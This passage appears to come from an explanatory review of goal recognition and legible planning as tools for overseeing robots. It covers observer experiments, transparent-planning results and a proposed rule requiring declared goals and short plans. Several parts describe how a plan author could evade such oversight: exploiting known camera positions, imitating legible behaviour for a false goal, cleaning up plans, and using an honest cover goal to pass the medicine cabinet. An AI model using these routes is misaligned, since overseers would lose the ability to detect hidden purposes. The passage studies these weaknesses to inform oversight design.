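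The observer that Zhang and colleagues designed learns both from seeing the agent and from failing to see it. It keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal. After each step, it predicts where the agent would go next under each goal, then lowers the probability of positions that conflict with what it observed. To choose its own next move, it simulates possible futures and favours moves likely to give one goal a high probability.

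They tested the method on grids with three candidate goals, using 50 tasks for each combination of grid size and starting distance. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it, except where obstacles blocked the view. The agent followed routes that were efficient under its private cost map, so they could look wasteful to the observer. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the time the agent arrived. "Near" means that the observer and agent started three squares apart, and "far" means seven squares on the small grid and ten on the large one.

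| Observer | 10 by 10, near | 10 by 10, far | 20 by 20, near | 20 by 20, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves at random, uses cost differences | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Finds and follows the agent, uses cost differences | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Tracks position and goal, heads for the likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Tracks position and goal, simulates futures | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

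Tracking the agent's position and goal together helped most. It also beat the cost-difference method when both used the same observations, because the cost-difference method doesn't use failures to see the agent as evidence. Simulating futures did poorly on the large grid with a distant agent, because the simulations ran only about four steps ahead and rarely reached a point where the observer would find the agent.

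The list always included the true goal, and the agent did not know about the observer. Zhang and colleagues leave adversaries to future work. An author who knew where the camera was could exploit the inference from missing sightings. More than half of the shortest routes to H avoid (2,2), so the robot could make H look less likely without any extra moves. An overseer who relies on a few cameras should probably keep the cameras' positions secret or change them unpredictably.

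### Agents that make their goals clear

Legible planning makes the agent, rather than the observer, responsible for making the goal clear. Kulkarni and colleagues define a j-legible plan as one that reaches the true goal and whose observations fit at most j candidate goals at the end. For example, a robot that can build chairs or tables should pick up a chair's seat before its legs, because tables also have legs. In a demonstration with a real robot, a person had to learn whether the robot was adding sugar or salt to a cup. The robot asked for the sugar, which got the person's attention, and then used a labelled container.

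With five candidate goals and j set to 3, legible plans took an average of 14 seconds to find in a storage domain, 204 in block stacking and 383 in a domain where a robot carries objects between rooms. Legible block-stacking plans produced 6.9 observations on average, compared with 9.3 for plans that kept all five goals possible. But some block-stacking problems had no legible plan, so an overseer who accepted only legible plans would have to refuse some honest tasks.

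In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) have the agent choose actions by how they will change the probabilities an observer assigns to its possible goals. In one example, a robot has to spell BASH, and the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The most efficient first step is the same for both words, so the robot instead starts with the letter S, which an efficient plan for HABS would not pick up first.

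They compared this agent with the ordinary planner LAMA in nine domains, counting actions until the true goal had a clear lead. When the observer used the 2010 formula, the transparent agent needed between 44% and 85% as many actions as LAMA. When the observer used landmarks, the two were about equal in five domains, and the transparent agent needed 34% to 92% more actions in the other four. A plan that is clear to one recogniser may therefore be unclear to another, so plan authors need to know which one the overseer uses.

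Clear plans are also not always short. The transparent agent may put off its goal while it signals, even stacking and unstacking the same block. A different observer would see those extra actions as padding.

Both methods assume that the observer knows the list of candidate goals and that the agent wants to be understood. Neither paper tests an agent that imitates clear behaviour for a false goal. Such an agent would produce the kind of misleading detour that was hardest to recognise in earlier experiments.

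### Requiring a declared goal and a short plan

An overseer could combine these ideas in a rule requiring plan authors to declare a goal and submit a plan that reaches it with few surplus actions and fits few other goals. This rule is an inference from the research, and none of these papers tested it.

The main benefit is that unexplained actions would become better evidence of a hidden purpose. Suppose 1% of plans have a hidden purpose, and half of those contain an action that the declared goal does not need. If 40% of honest plans also contain one, finding such an action raises the probability of a hidden purpose only to 1.2%. If authors had to remove surplus actions before submitting, and only 2% of honest plans still contained one, the same finding would raise the probability to 20%.

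But adversaries would adapt. If they also cleaned up their plans, so that only 5% contained an unexplained action, finding such an action would raise the probability to just 2.5%. The rule would then work mainly by limiting what a plan can do, and much less by exposing authors who break it.

A length limit can restrict a plan even if the overseer has no list of hidden goals. If the declared goal is charging and the limit is 12 moves, the robot can visit only squares in the rectangle with corners at (4,6) and (8,0), or next to its sides. Going to H first would take at least 18 moves by any route, so an adversary cannot do it within the limit. The overseer can also inspect everything within the robot's reach, which is much easier than imagining every purpose the plan's author might have.

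For tasks with objects, the overseer would need to calculate the shortest plan for the declared goal or check for redundant actions. A very tight limit on plan length could rule out honest precautions, as redundant-action checks could, and would also leave no steps for recovering from a dropped object. The overseer could allow recovery steps only when the robot reports a failure, but would then have to check that the failure was real.

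Honest users would also lose flexibility. They would have to declare each errand they combined, and could no longer choose a roundabout route for reasons that the overseer's model omits. If the hospital accepted only goals from an approved list, an author could not invent a temperature reading to justify opening the store-room, but staff with unusual, legitimate tasks would have to wait for approval.

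Even a strict version of the rule allows a cover goal. An author could honestly declare charging as a goal and submit a 10-move plan with no surplus moves that still brings the robot to the medicine cabinet at (8,3) on the way.
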